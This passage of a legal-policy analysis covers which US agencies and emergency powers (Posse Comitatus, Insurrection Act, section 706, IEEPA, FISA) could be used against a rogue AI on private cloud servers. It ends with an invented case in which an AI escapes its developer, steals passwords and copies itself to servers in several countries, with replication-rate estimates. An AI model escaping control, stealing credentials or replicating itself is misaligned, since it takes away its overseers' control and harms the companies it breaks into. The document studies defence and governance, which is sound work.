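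The agency must put the request in writing and promise to reimburse the Defense Department. For a cyber incident, the 2017 memorandum also required the organization receiving help to acknowledge in writing that the help might include the military, working through the lead agency. It required written permission for the Defense Department to access the relevant information and systems as well. The Denver company could sign for the space it rents. If the team also had to work on the cloud provider's management software, the provider would have to sign too.

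A civilian agency sends its request to the office of the Defense Department's executive secretary, unless the Secretary of Defense has delegated approval. The department then assesses the request against six criteria.

| Criterion | What the department considers | How it applies to a rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | Whether the support complies with the law | Usually the main difficulty: the team needs consent or a warrant, and can't conduct the search itself |
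| Lethality | Whether military personnel might use lethal force or face it | Rarely a problem for people working at keyboards |
| Risk | The safety of military personnel | Low, especially if the team works remotely |
| Cost | Who pays, and the effect on the defense budget | Probably modest for a small team, but open-ended if the AI keeps moving |
| Appropriateness | Whether helping is in the department's interest | Stronger if the AI also threatens military suppliers, weaker if a private firm could do the work |
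| Readiness | The effect on the department's primary missions | Serious if the AI is attacking military networks that the same team defends |

The 2017 memorandum gave particular weight to how helping would affect the military's own networks, systems and capabilities. For example, the AI or another intruder might copy a secret tool that a team used on a commercial server.

These criteria suit hurricane response better than action against a server. Lethality covers only lethal force by or against military personnel, and risk covers only those personnel's safety, so no criterion expressly covers patients whose hospital depends on the server. The requesting agency should address the danger to patients even though the review doesn't formally require it.

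Who approves the request depends on the kind of help. The assistant secretary responsible for homeland defense can approve many requests, including requests for non-lethal help to law enforcement that is unrelated to arrests, searches or seizures. The secretary of defense makes most other decisions about helping law enforcement. A CISA request for engineers might therefore need only the assistant secretary's approval, while an FBI request for help with a warrant would probably go to the secretary.

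Once the department approves, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff identifies suitable forces and releases the orders. The lead agency decides what it needs done, but the forces stay under military command. The directive sets no deadline for the department's decision, and an AI can copy itself in seconds. CISA and the FBI could save time by agreeing on standard permission forms with the large cloud providers in advance.

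### One request that should work and two that should not

Suppose the Denver company has invited CISA to help remove the AI, and CISA's team has got stuck. A sound request might read like this:

> CISA requests a team of up to eight specialists in cloud systems for 14 days to help the Denver company remove an AI program from 40 servers that it rents in Virginia. CISA leads asset response in this incident and is acting at the company's request. The AI restarts itself after each removal, and CISA and a private firm have been unable to find out how. The team will examine copies of the affected servers and advise the company's engineers, who will make all changes themselves. It will not collect evidence for a criminal case or enter any other customer's systems. The company understands that this help may include military personnel. We attach its written acknowledgment, its permission to access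 the 40 servers and a list of them. The company may withdraw its permission at any time. Three hospitals keep patient records on these servers, and the company will not take any server offline until the hospitals have confirmed that their backups work. CISA will reimburse the Department of Defense for up to $400,000 under the Economy Act.

The request identifies a specific gap in CISA's abilities and leaves every change to the owner. The Defense Department can estimate the cost and tell when the job will end. If the FBI made the request, it would attach the warrant and ask the team to study copies that agents had already made, or to show agents how to use a tool. That request would need a closer legal review, because the department's rules restrict forensic work for civilian criminal cases.

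If the company refuses to let CISA in and CISA asks Cyber Command to disable the server anyway, the Defense Department should reject the request as unlawful. CISA has no power to enter over the company's objection, so it can't give Cyber Command that power. Offering to pay or stressing the urgency wouldn't make the request lawful.

An FBI request could also fail despite a valid warrant. Suppose the FBI asks Cyber Command to "execute the attached warrant by locating and deleting the AI" on 12 servers. The request would fail because service members would be carrying out the search and seizure, even though a judge had approved both. The FBI could fix the request by having its own agents find and delete the AI while the military team explained the tool.

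### Where the money comes from

The Economy Act of 1932 lets one federal agency pay another for goods or services, and it would be the usual basis for CISA's request. The ordering agency must have the money available and must decide that the order is in the government's best interest and that a private company couldn't do the work as conveniently or cheaply. The last requirement could be an obstacle, since private incident response firms remove intruders from cloud servers every day. CISA would have to explain what the military team could do that those firms couldn't, such as recognize a technique that Cyber Command had seen abroad.

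The department can sometimes waive reimbursement. Davis and Biller describe an exception to the Economy Act for help given during normal training or with equivalent training value, but the department's directive ties that exception to section 277 of Title 10, which concerns support for law enforcement. The directive lets the assistant secretary waive up to $500,000 under it. So the FBI might qualify, but CISA may not when it isn't acting as a law enforcement agency.

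The Stafford Act of 1988, the main disaster relief law, covers "major disasters" and "emergencies". A major disaster must be a natural catastrophe or, whatever its cause, a "fire, flood, or explosion". If an AI cut off a city's electricity, the outage would not qualify unless it led to one of those. The term "emergency" is broader and covers any occasion when the president decides that a state needs federal help to save lives, protect property or public health, or avert a catastrophe. If an AI disabled a water system, that could easily qualify as an emergency.

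The governor normally has to ask for a declaration and show that the state can't cope. The president can declare an emergency without a governor's request if the federal government has primary responsibility for the response, as President Clinton did after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995. The act mainly helps with the damage the AI has done. It can pay for generators and drinking water, but it doesn't authorize anyone to enter the Denver company's server, and it is not an exception to the Posse Comitatus Act.

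In 2021, Congress created a power meant for computer incidents. The secretary of homeland security, after consulting the national cyber director, can declare a "significant incident" if one has happened or is about to happen and ordinary resources probably won't be enough. CISA then coordinates the federal agencies' asset response and can draw on a fund for which Congress provided $100 million over five years. The fund can pay for hunting an intruder on a private victim's network. A declaration lasts up to 120 days, and the secretary can renew it. The power expires in November 2028.

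An AI that broke into a server should fit that law's definition, which requires that the danger to information or systems arise "without lawful authority". The definition fits less clearly if the AI uses an account its owner gave it. It also excludes military and other national security systems. A declaration would give CISA money and a clearer coordinating role. It would not let CISA enter a private server without permission, so it wouldn't expand the authority Cyber Command could borrow from CISA.

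### When there is no time to ask the Pentagon

Under Directive 3025.18, military commanders have immediate response authority, a limited power to help first and seek approval later. A commander may use it when a civil authority requests help to save lives, prevent suffering or reduce great property damage, but only if conditions are "imminently serious" and there is no time to get permission from above. A commander near a collapsed bridge or a forest fire might use it.

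An oral request is enough at first, but a written one must follow. The commander can't refuse or delay help on the grounds that the requester is unable to promise payment. The commander must report the response up the chain of command immediately and, within 72 hours of the request, reconsider whether the military is still needed.

The 2017 memorandum narrowed this power for incidents outside military networks, as Davis and Biller explain. Only the lead agency for threat or asset response could make the request. Suppose an AI is shutting down ventilators at a hospital in San Antonio, and an Air Force cyber unit is based across the city. Under the memorandum, the FBI or CISA could ask the base for help, but the mayor couldn't. If the memorandum has lapsed with no replacement, the mayor's request might now be enough, because the general directive accepts requests from civil authorities and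 doesn't require those authorities to be federal. A private hospital still couldn't make the request itself.

With the hospital's permission, the unit could then help the hospital's engineers disconnect the ventilators from the network. If the AI was attacking from the Denver company's server and the company refused to cooperate, the unit couldn't use immediate response authority to crash the server, because the directive forbids any response that subjects civilians to "regulatory, prescriptive, proscriptive, or compulsory" military power. The unit would also have trouble showing that it had no time to ask for approval, since a commander who can connect to a server in Virginia can usually contact the Pentagon.

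### The NSA's separate route

The NSA can help under a separate authority, section 2.6 of Executive Order 12333. The Defense Department's directive on civil support does not cover help that its intelligence agencies give under that order, so the six criteria do not apply to the NSA's help.

Section 2.6 lets an intelligence agency provide "specialized equipment, technical knowledge, or assistance of expert personnel" for use by any federal department or agency. It may help local police in the same way only when lives are in danger. The general counsel of the NSA or the Defense Department must approve each time the NSA lends experts. The Defense Department's 2013 rules on support for law enforcement also require the secretary of defense to approve requests that involve the department's intelligence agencies.

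The order doesn't require a general counsel's approval each time the NSA shares equipment or knowledge. So an NSA analyst might need fewer formalities to answer a CISA engineer's question about how malicious code hides itself than to go work at CISA for a month. But the line between sharing knowledge and lending the person who has it isn't clear, so a careful NSA lawyer would get approval before a few calls turned into daily work on a case.

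If FBI agents had lawfully copied the Denver company's server but couldn't tell which files belonged to the AI, an NSA expert in how models store information could help them find out. The expert would work under the FBI's warrant and for the FBI's purposes. The NSA couldn't use the expert's assignment to add the company's files to its own intelligence databases, and neither section 2.6 nor a general counsel's approval would permit surveillance that FISA or the Wiretap Act forbids.

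Another part of section 2.6 lets intelligence agencies take part in law enforcement investigations of foreign spying, international terrorism or international drug trafficking. That could give them a larger role if a foreign intelligence service were running the AI, but it adds little if nobody is directing it.

The FBI would need to use section 2.6 to get help from an NSA analyst and a request for defense support to get help from a Cyber Command operator, even though both answer to General Rudd and may work in the same building at Fort Meade.

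### The National Guard

A governor can send a National Guard cyber team without asking the Pentagon. In late July 2025 hackers attacked the computers of St. Paul, Minnesota, and the city shut down much of its own network to contain them. The city's staff and the private firms helping them could not handle the attack alone, so the city asked for the National Guard. On July 29 Governor Tim Walz activated the Guard's cyber specialists, who worked alongside the city while the FBI investigated.

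Guard members can work in three legal positions. In St. Paul they were on state active duty, which means that the governor commands them, the state pays them, and the Posse Comitatus Act doesn't apply. But this status limits their access to federal equipment. Davis and Biller warn that the federal government may restrict some cyber tools to federal systems, and that Guard members on state active duty can't use military networks or tools classified above Secret. A team might therefore have to work without its best software.

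Under Title 32 of the US Code, the governor remains in command of National Guard members but the federal government pays them. The secretary of defense can use this status to fill a request for defense support if the governor agrees. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 3025.22* (2013) barred Guard members from taking over another federal agency's responsibilities unless the secretary had approved that agency's request and the agency was paying. Under that rule, CISA would need the secretary's approval and would have to pay before it could use Title 32 to make up for the staff it has lost.

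If the president calls Guard members into federal service under Title 10, they legally become federal troops, so the Posse Comitatus Act applies to them as it does to the rest of Cyber Command's force.

When state and federal teams work on the same incident, one officer, called a dual-status commander, can command both through separate chains of command. GAO found in 2016 that Pentagon guidance did not make clear what that officer would do in a cyber incident.

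If the Denver company wanted help, a Guard team could be a good alternative to Cyber Command. Virginia's governor could activate a team to work on the servers there, and a compact lets states lend one another personnel. If the company refused, state command would remove the Posse Comitatus problem but not the other legal problems. The Fourth Amendment binds state governments too, and the federal hacking law's exemption usually wouldn't cover a Guard cyber team. A governor also can't give orders in other states, so if the AI moved from Virginia to Oregon, Oregon's governor would have to act too.

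### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a policy task force with no troops, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the group's job includes reviewing how agencies learn about AI-related breaches, hacks and other failures, and recommending ways to improve the government's response, including under its existing authorities.

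*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15. That began a 120-day period that would end around February 12, 2027. The members agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on AI risks, including "model control and accountability", and did not discuss new laws or rules. Emil Michael, a defense under secretary and one of the group's vice chairs, is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards).

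Clayton has said that companies are responsible for what their AI does, and the Force's first case followed that approach. Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported that officials told Anthropic to help the affected organizations patch their systems and to prevent a repeat, and that the Force was considering mandatory reporting. This was a sensible start with a known and willing developer, but it doesn't test what the government would do about an AI whose developer was unknown or no longer controlled it.

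The Justice Department has since set up its own task force, which includes the FBI and is the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The link matters because the FBI and CISA would lead most of the response to a real incident, but neither is among the group's four leaders.

By early December the Force did not appear to have published any findings. It could recommend two useful changes that need no new law. The Defense Department could reissue the 2017 memorandum with clear rules on who may request immediate help. The White House could name a lead agency for control incidents that aren't cyber incidents.

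## What a president could order in an emergency

A president who thought these requests too slow might order Cyber Command to disable the AI without waiting for a civilian agency to ask. Government lawyers would need a legal basis for the order, and would look for one in the Insurrection Act, section 706 of the Communications Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. They would also consider two powers that presidents trace to the Constitution, one to repel sudden attacks and one to protect federal property. Some of these would support strong measures against a foreign state running the AI, but none clearly covers an AI that nobody directs.

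### The steel mill case

Judges would probably evaluate the order under *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman expected a strike to stop steel production, so he ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. No statute authorized the seizure, and Truman relied on his constitutional powers, including his power as commander in chief. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3.

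Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence than the Court's own. He sorted presidential actions into three categories. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action. If Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden it, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends on the circumstances. When a president acts against the will of Congress, that power is at its "lowest ebb", and the president wins only if the Constitution grants a power that Congress can't restrict.

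The Denver company's server resembles a steel mill in that both are private property the government wants to control because of an emergency. Jackson rejected the idea that the commander in chief of the army and navy also commands "the country, its industries and its inhabitants". Nunn applies those words to the use of troops at home.

### The Insurrection Act

Nunn writes that a president can in effect suspend the Posse Comitatus Act by invoking the Insurrection Act. The U.S. Code's *Insurrection* (2023) provides three grounds for invoking it. Section 251 lets the president send troops against an insurrection in a state if the state's legislature requests it, or if the governor does when the legislature can't meet. Section 252 requires no request and applies when the president considers that "unlawful obstructions, combinations, or assemblages, or rebellion" make it impracticable to enforce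 federal law through the courts. Section 253 covers "insurrection, domestic violence, unlawful combination, or conspiracy" that obstructs federal law, or that deprives people of constitutional rights their state can't or won't protect. "Domestic violence" here means riots and similar disorder.

Nearly all of these words describe people acting together. A lawyer could call 700 cooperating AI agents a "combination", but the word ordinarily means a group of people who have joined forces. The government would probably have the best case under "obstructions", which doesn't obviously require a human. If an AI locked every federal court in Virginia out of its files, that might be an obstruction.

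Two other parts of the act weaken this reading. Section 252 applies only when the courts can't deal with the problem, and they usually can if a judge can approve a warrant by telephone and the cloud provider will obey it. Section 254 requires the president to order the insurgents to "disperse and retire peaceably to their abodes", an order that doesn't make sense for a program.

In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, Congress widened the act by rewriting section 253 to let the president use troops after a natural disaster or terrorist attack, and required notice to Congress. It restored the old text in 2008. A lawyer who argued that the act covers technological disasters would have to explain why Congress removed the passage about disasters.

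The act fits much better if people are using the AI to resist the government. A militia that shut down federal courts with AI agents would be an unlawful combination, and the president could then order Cyber Command to disable the militia's servers.

A court might not question the president's decision to invoke the act. The Supreme Court held in *Martin v. Mott* (1827) that the president alone decides whether an emergency justifies calling out the militia. But judges can review what the troops do next. In *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932), the governor of Texas had declared martial law and used the National Guard to limit production at private oil wells, although there was no riot. The Court upheld an order against him. The Denver company would cite that case because, like the well owners, it had not attacked anyone.

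### Repelling a sudden attack

Delegates to the 1787 Constitutional Convention gave Congress the power to "declare" war rather than to "make" it. According to James Madison's notes, this left the president free to repel sudden attacks. The Supreme Court relied on similar reasoning in the *Prize Cases* (1863), which upheld President Lincoln's blockade of southern ports. Nunn thinks the president's power to repel attacks would probably extend to a major terrorist attack, but notes that the Court has never recognized a similar power over domestic crises that don't involve an attack by an enemy.

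If Chinese intelligence were using the server in Virginia to open dams and derail trains, the president could claim this power with some confidence. The enemy would be foreign even though its weapon was inside the country. Stealing passwords would be espionage or crime, not the kind of attack Madison had in mind.

An AI that nobody directs may do as much damage as an army, but there is no enemy behind it. The government could reply that a president who sees a missile coming may shoot it down without first finding out who fired it. That is a good argument in the first hours, when a foreign state might still be responsible. It weakens as investigators find evidence that nobody is directing the AI, and it no longer applies once the danger has passed.

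The National Interest's *Can Democracy Endure Where the Cyber Things Are?* discusses this power together with the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which generally limits a president to 60 days of hostilities without approval from Congress. That limit may matter little here, because typing commands at Fort Meade may not count as "hostilities" and the operation could be over in an hour.

### Protecting federal property and functions

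Presidents have also claimed an inherent power to protect the federal government's property and work. In *In re Neagle* (1890), the Supreme Court held that the executive branch could assign a marshal to guard a justice whose life was in danger, although no statute specifically provided for it. According to Nunn, the Defense Department goes further, claiming in its policy that troops may act when state and local authorities can't or won't protect federal property and functions. The current policy cites no legal basis for this, though regulations the department rescinded in 2018 cited the Constitution.

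The government doesn't need this power to remove an AI from its own systems, but it would need it to act on the Denver company's server, even if the AI was using that server to attack Social Security's computers. Authority to defend a federal computer doesn't imply authority to enter the private computer an attack comes from.

The Posse Comitatus Act is another obstacle, as Judge Breyer held in the Los Angeles case. Officials might cite a 2002 resolution in which Congress found that the Act doesn't prevent a president from using troops to meet constitutional obligations in a "war, insurrection, or other serious emergency". Nunn answers that the resolution was mainly meant to reaffirm the Act, and that such a finding can't amend it.

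### Section 706 of the Communications Act

Some writers call section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. § 606) an internet "kill switch". The section has different rules for radio and wires. After proclaiming a national emergency or a "state of public peril or disaster", the president may close radio stations or put them under a government department's control. To do the same with wires, which would include the cables into a data center, the president must proclaim "a state or threat of war involving the United States".

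The statute doesn't allow the president to close wired networks in an ordinary national emergency. An AI that escaped from a California laboratory could create such an emergency without any threat of war. Popular accounts tend to blur the difference. Brookings' *Could Donald Trump claim a national security threat to shut down the internet?* presents the "interest of the national security" as all a president needs to shut down these networks, and JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) describes the section's powers together as available in wartime or a national emergency.

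If a foreign state were running the AI, the president might be able to proclaim a threat of war. Section 706 would then let any government department, including the Defense Department, use or control a "facility or station for wire communication", as long as the government paid the owner. No other statute comes as close to putting Cyber Command in charge of equipment in a commercial data center. But it's doubtful that a rented server is a wire communication facility, because a server running an AI mainly computes, while a router clearly helps to carry communications. Closing the cable into the building would be easier to justify, but it would cut off every other customer there.

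The section's history suggests that Congress had war in mind. President Wilson used an earlier radio law to put the country's stations under the Navy during the First World War, according to *Does the Communications Act of 1934 Contain a Hidden Internet Kill Switch?* (Opderbeck, 2013). President Roosevelt issued an order on radio stations and priority communications three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Congress added the power over wires the next month, and a congressional report on the bill explained that a similar power from the First World War had lapsed. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law describes the section as "little used and largely forgotten".

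Lawyers disagree about how much power Section 706 of the Communications Act gives the president. A 2010 Senate report concluded that it lets a president take over wire communications, according to VOX-Pol's *The Law that Could Allow Trump to Shut Down the U.S. Internet*. Laura West, then deputy chief of national security law at Cyber Command, thought most scholars had accepted this broad reading too quickly. Her *Building Cyber Walls* (2021), written in a personal capacity, concluded that the president lacks "clear and assured power" to force an internet shutdown.

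A company might also defy the order. The section's maximum fine for a corporation is $5,000, although general sentencing law may allow more. Representative Lieu's bill would set far higher penalties.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the legal basis for most American sanctions. It lets a president who has declared a national emergency block transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreigner has "any interest". The emergency must concern an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes "in whole or substantial part" from outside the United States, according to the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers*. President Obama declared an emergency over malicious cyber activity in 2015, after North Korea's attack on Sony Pictures, and West reports that presidents kept renewing it.

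If a foreign gang had rented the server in Virginia, the government could use IEEPA to block the gang's account, and the provider would have to stop serving the gang. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. Blocking the account might stop the AI without a break-in, which IEEPA doesn't authorize.

The act has exceptions for personal communications that transfer nothing of value and for many imports and exports of information. A developer might argue that a model's weights are information and fall under the second exception, but that exception excludes some items that export law controls.

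An AI developed in California and acting without anyone's direction would not meet IEEPA's foreign-threat requirement. If copies in Frankfurt began attacking targets in Virginia, officials could argue that a substantial part of the threat now came from abroad, but its source would still be an American laboratory. A president might make the argument anyway. The Brennan Center, which wants Congress to reform IEEPA, quotes a 1987 complaint that the law's criteria are vague and that Congress has little say in how it is used.

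### How secure each claim would be

The table starts with the most secure claims and uses Jackson's three categories: Congress has authorized the action (first), Congress has been silent (second), or the action goes against the will of Congress (third).

| Power | If a foreign state runs the AI | If nobody directs the AI |
|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | First category for blocking accounts and payments, but not for hacking | Probably unavailable, because the threat began in the United States |
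| Repelling a sudden attack | Strong without a statute if the attack is severe | Plausible in the first hours, then weak |
| Section 706, wires | First category after a proclamation of war or a threat of war, but doubtful for a server | Unavailable without a threat of war |
| Insurrection Act | First category only if people inside the country are part of an insurrection, conspiracy or similar group | Doubtful, because the act's words describe people |
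| Protecting federal property and functions | Probably third category for entering a private server | Probably third category for entering a private server |

If the statute a president relies on doesn't cover the operation, the president could argue that Congress has been silent, which would put the order in the second category. This argument would be most plausible if the operation wasn't law enforcement, because the Posse Comitatus Act then wouldn't apply. But Congress has passed laws on hacking and surveillance, and it allowed the seizure of wired networks only during war or a threat of war. Jackson put Truman in the third category for a similar reason, because Congress had passed laws on when the government could seize private property and Truman hadn't followed them.

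### Healey and Rosenzweig's warning

Jason Healey, a cyber policy scholar at Columbia University, and Paul Rosenzweig, a former homeland security official, doubt that these limits would hold in practice. In *Coming Soon?* (June 2025), they argued that there were "few remaining obstacles" to offensive cyber operations at home, though they were worried about operations against a president's political opponents rather than against AI. If a president can lawfully send the 82nd Airborne Division into Washington, they reasoned, there is little to stop the same president from sending Cyber Command into domestic networks. They thought officials would act first and leave the courts to respond afterward.

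They argued in part that military operations under Title 10 would bypass FISA because it applies only to intelligence operations under Title 50. The statute's wording doesn't support this. FISA is printed in Title 50, but its place in the code doesn't determine who must obey it. Neither its definitions of electronic surveillance nor its criminal penalties contain an exception for the armed forces. FISA also lets the attorney general authorize surveillance without a court order for up to 15 days after Congress declares war, which would make little sense if military operations were already exempt.

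Healey and Rosenzweig's argument is stronger if the operation only destroys, because a command that deleted the AI without acquiring any information might fall outside FISA. But the team would probably have to look inside the server first to find the AI, and FISA could apply to that search. Healey and Rosenzweig also acknowledged that no court had decided whether FISA binds forces fighting an invasion or insurrection at home.

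Defense One's *Could Trump Deploy US Cyber Command Against Protestors?*, written in 2020, took the opposite view of the statute. It argued that FISA, the hacking law and the wiretap law would still apply after a president invoked the Insurrection Act. It also anticipated the government's reply that section 253 lets the president suppress an insurrection with troops or "by any other means". The government's lawyers would say that if soldiers may shoot insurgents, surely they may disable the insurgents' computers. That argument might help with the hacking law, but it would not exempt the government from FISA, because section 253 doesn't mention surveillance.

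In *Cyber Operations on Domestic Networks Redux* (November 2025), Healey and Rosenzweig were more alarmed about the president's intentions but more cautious about the law. They wrote that the Posse Comitatus Act probably still limits regular cyber forces unless the president invokes the Insurrection Act. The rulings against troop deployments show that judges can be an obstacle. But a governor who would see soldiers arriving in a city might never learn of an operation against a server, and so might never challenge it in court.

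### The October 2001 memorandum

The Justice Department once secretly accepted an argument much like the one Healey and Rosenzweig fear. In a memorandum completed on October 23, 2001, John Yoo and Robert Delahunty of the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Constitution and the authorization of force Congress had just passed both allowed the use of the military against terrorists inside the United States. They argued that the Posse Comitatus Act didn't apply because the troops would be fighting a war, not enforcing the law. They also thought the Fourth Amendment wouldn't apply to such operations, so soldiers could have raided an American home without a warrant.

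In 2002, according to former officials, Vice President Dick Cheney cited the 2001 memorandum when he argued for sending troops to arrest terrorism suspects in Lackawanna, New York. President Bush sent the FBI instead. The public learned of the memorandum's Fourth Amendment conclusion in 2008, from a footnote in another memorandum the government had released. That October, Steven Bradbury, who then led the Office of Legal Counsel, warned officials against relying on the 2001 memorandum. The Justice Department published that memorandum and Bradbury's warning in March 2009.

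Bradbury's warning does not bind later administrations, so a future Justice Department could revive Yoo and Delahunty's reasoning. But that reasoning would fit a rogue AI badly, because it relied on a war against an enemy and a vote in Congress, and neither would exist if nobody were directing the AI.

### The risk of a pretext and the risk of delay

A president could use an AI emergency as a pretext for military action in domestic networks. Outsiders would find it harder to check whether a program has copied itself to 40 servers than whether there is a riot in Los Angeles. Officials could also claim that the AI was running on almost any server, including a newspaper's or an opposing party's. Jackson wrote that the Constitution's framers knew how emergencies "afford a ready pretext for usurpation". Emergencies also tend to last. When West wrote her article, 35 national emergencies were in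 force, the oldest dating from the Iran hostage crisis of 1979.

Troops can do harm even when the emergency is real. Nunn recounts that during the 1992 Los Angeles riots, Marines went with two police officers to a house where someone fired through the door. An officer shouted "Cover me", meaning that the Marines should aim their weapons and be ready. The Marines took it as a request for covering fire and shot more than 200 bullets into the house. Nobody died. A military team could similarly misunderstand a hospital engineer who asked it to "isolate" a server that patients might be depending on.

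The opposite worry is that officials will argue about authority while the AI spreads. West's example is NotPetya, malicious code that Russia released against Ukraine in 2017. It spread automatically to other countries, reaching hospitals and shipping companies, and cost about $10 billion worldwide. An AI that could change its methods as it spread might be harder to contain. West also thought a president without clear authority might claim doubtful powers anyway, and that this would almost certainly make the response less effective. For example, a cloud provider might refuse to cooperate until a court ruled.

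This is a good reason to write a clearer law, but it doesn't justify stretching the existing ones. In most cases the provider can cut off the machine before the military can break into it, so unclear military authority would cause little delay. It would do more harm in a rare case where no provider could act and people were dying. West proposes a national program for quarantining infected computers and networks. Defense One suggests different powers for different levels of crisis, with domestic cyber operations allowed only at the highest level.

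Congress could also borrow from a 1792 law on calling out the militia. According to the Congressional Research Service, that law required a federal judge to notify the president that the courts and marshals couldn't cope with resistance to federal law, and it set a 30-day limit. Another model is a bill by Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, which Congress did not pass. According to *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, from her office, the bill would have limited section 706 to imminent and specific threats, and required the least restrictive measure and notice to congressional leaders within 12 hours. The government would also have had to compensate providers and their customers.

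### Who could stop an unlawful order

A court could order the military to stop, but only if someone with a stake in the case sued. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 surveillance because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was monitoring them or certainly would. The Denver company would have the same problem after a secret operation. Even if it suspected the government and sued, the government could ask the judge to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets, and the company might lose without that evidence.

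Congress could hold hearings, cut off money or vote to end a declared emergency, but the president can veto that vote, as President Trump did when Congress voted to end the border wall emergency he declared in 2019. IEEPA requires the president to report to Congress immediately. The Insurrection Act requires a proclamation but, as Defense One points out, no report on what the troops do afterward. Members who learned of an operation in a classified briefing couldn't freely tell the public. Some orders may already be drafted. Brookings' *Donald Trump has threatened to shut down broadcasters, but can he?* describes secret "Presidential Emergency Action Documents", which reportedly include the powers in section 706.

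Military lawyers could advise General Rudd that the order was unlawful. Senior officials have resisted a president before. In 2020 General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Attorney General William Barr dissuaded President Trump from using the 82nd Airborne Division in Washington. But Healey and Rosenzweig note that the administration has since dismissed General Haugh, senior military lawyers and General Milley's successor as chairman, so officers know they could be dismissed for refusing. The people who carry out the order also don't share the president's broad immunity from prosecution for official acts.

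An order to stop a dangerous AI would be especially hard to refuse because its purpose would look reasonable. If the Justice Department's legal opinion were classified, lawyers at the NSA and Cyber Command might see only its conclusion. Few people outside the government could have challenged the 2001 memorandum while it was secret.

Cloud companies could insist on a warrant, sue or stop selling services to the military. Healey and Rosenzweig point to Microsoft, which restricted some services in Israel after a report that an Israeli military unit was using its cloud to track Palestinians' phone calls. But the largest providers depend on federal contracts, which gives them a reason not to resist. They also can't resist an operation they don't know about. If Cyber Command entered the Denver company's server secretly, the provider's staff might see signs of a break-in without knowing who was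 responsible. They might mistake the military team for part of the AI's attack and lock it out, so a president with a sound legal basis would have good reason to tell the provider first.

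## A worked case from first report to shutdown

The following case is invented. At 8 a.m. Eastern time on Monday, January 11, 2027, a cloud provider in Virginia notices that a Denver company that normally rents a few ordinary servers has rented dozens of high-end AI chips overnight. The company says it didn't order them. Over the weekend, an AI built by a Boston company escaped, stole customers' passwords and copied itself to rented machines in Virginia, Oregon, Ohio and Frankfurt, each at a different provider. It is now breaking into software companies and stealing more passwords.

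At 8 a.m. nine copies are running: three in Virginia, three in Oregon, two in Ohio and one in Frankfurt. The attacks haven't injured anyone. Each copy has its own weights, so the Boston company can't stop it remotely. The case assumes the law as of early December 2026, and that the agencies still follow the 2016 division of work and the 2017 conditions for military help. The approval times are estimates, because the public record doesn't show how long approval would take for a rogue AI.

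### How fast the AI can spread

Suppose the model takes up one terabyte and the AI can use all of a ten-gigabit link. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits and the link carries 10 billion bits a second, so a copy takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. In practice it would take somewhat longer, because other customers share the link and the new machine has to load the weights before running them.

| Step | Time | Copies one link could send in that time |
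|---|---|---|
| The AI copies itself once | 13 minutes (calculated) | 1 |
| A provider suspends an account it has identified | 15 minutes to 1 hour (estimate) | 1 to 4 |
| The FBI gets a warrant by telephone | 3 to 12 hours (estimate) | 13 to 54 |
| The attorney general approves emergency surveillance under FISA | 6 to 24 hours (estimate) | 27 to 108 |
| The Defense Department approves a request for military help | 1 to 3 days (estimate) | 108 to 324 |

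Each new copy could also send copies of its own, so the number could double every 13 minutes. At that rate, one copy would become more than 130 million in six hours. The AI would run out of machines long before then, because each copy needs expensive chips and an account that can rent them. Its growth therefore depends mainly on how many suitable accounts it can steal.

According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), an AI that copies itself can survive in practice once it starts new copies faster than defenders take old ones down. Suppose this AI copies itself into two suitable accounts an hour and the responders close three. Starting from the original nine copies, they would eliminate every copy in nine hours. If they first waited a day for permission, they would face 57 copies and need another 57 hours. If they could close only two an hour, they would never catch up.

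Some legal deadlines don't delay the response. The attorney general has seven days to apply for a court order after emergency surveillance is approved, and Congress must be notified of some military operations within 48 hours after they occur. Only the steps required before anyone may act on the machine give the AI more time.

### One hour: cut off the first copies

By 9 a.m. the Virginia provider has to decide whether to watch its three copies or cut them off. Watching might reveal where the other copies are, but these three are attacking other companies, so the provider disconnects them from the network, copies their disks and memory, and suspends the account. Its network records then show one-terabyte transfers to Oregon, Ohio and Frankfurt.

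*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes an early "self-exfiltration window", when a capable AI has become independent but still relies on a few machines that people can identify. The AI in this case already has copies at four providers, so the window is closing.

The Virginia provider calls the FBI and CISA and gives the other providers the addresses that received the transfers. It should call Frankfurt early, because it's 3 p.m. there and the staff who could act will soon go home. Files on the copied disks point to the Boston company, which compares hash values and confirms that the model is its own. Such quick confirmation is optimistic, given how long OpenAI took to recognize its own agents in July.

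The NSA and Cyber Command do not need to shut anything down yet, but CISA should alert both so that they can check military and classified networks for the stolen passwords.

At 10:30 the four providers start phoning customers before letting their accounts rent high-end chips for the first time. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, suggest strict identity checks at cloud providers as one way to slow a rogue AI's spread. In this case, the calls stop the AI from gaining new machines. By then it has started 14 copies, and 11 are still running.

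### Six hours: shut down the rest together

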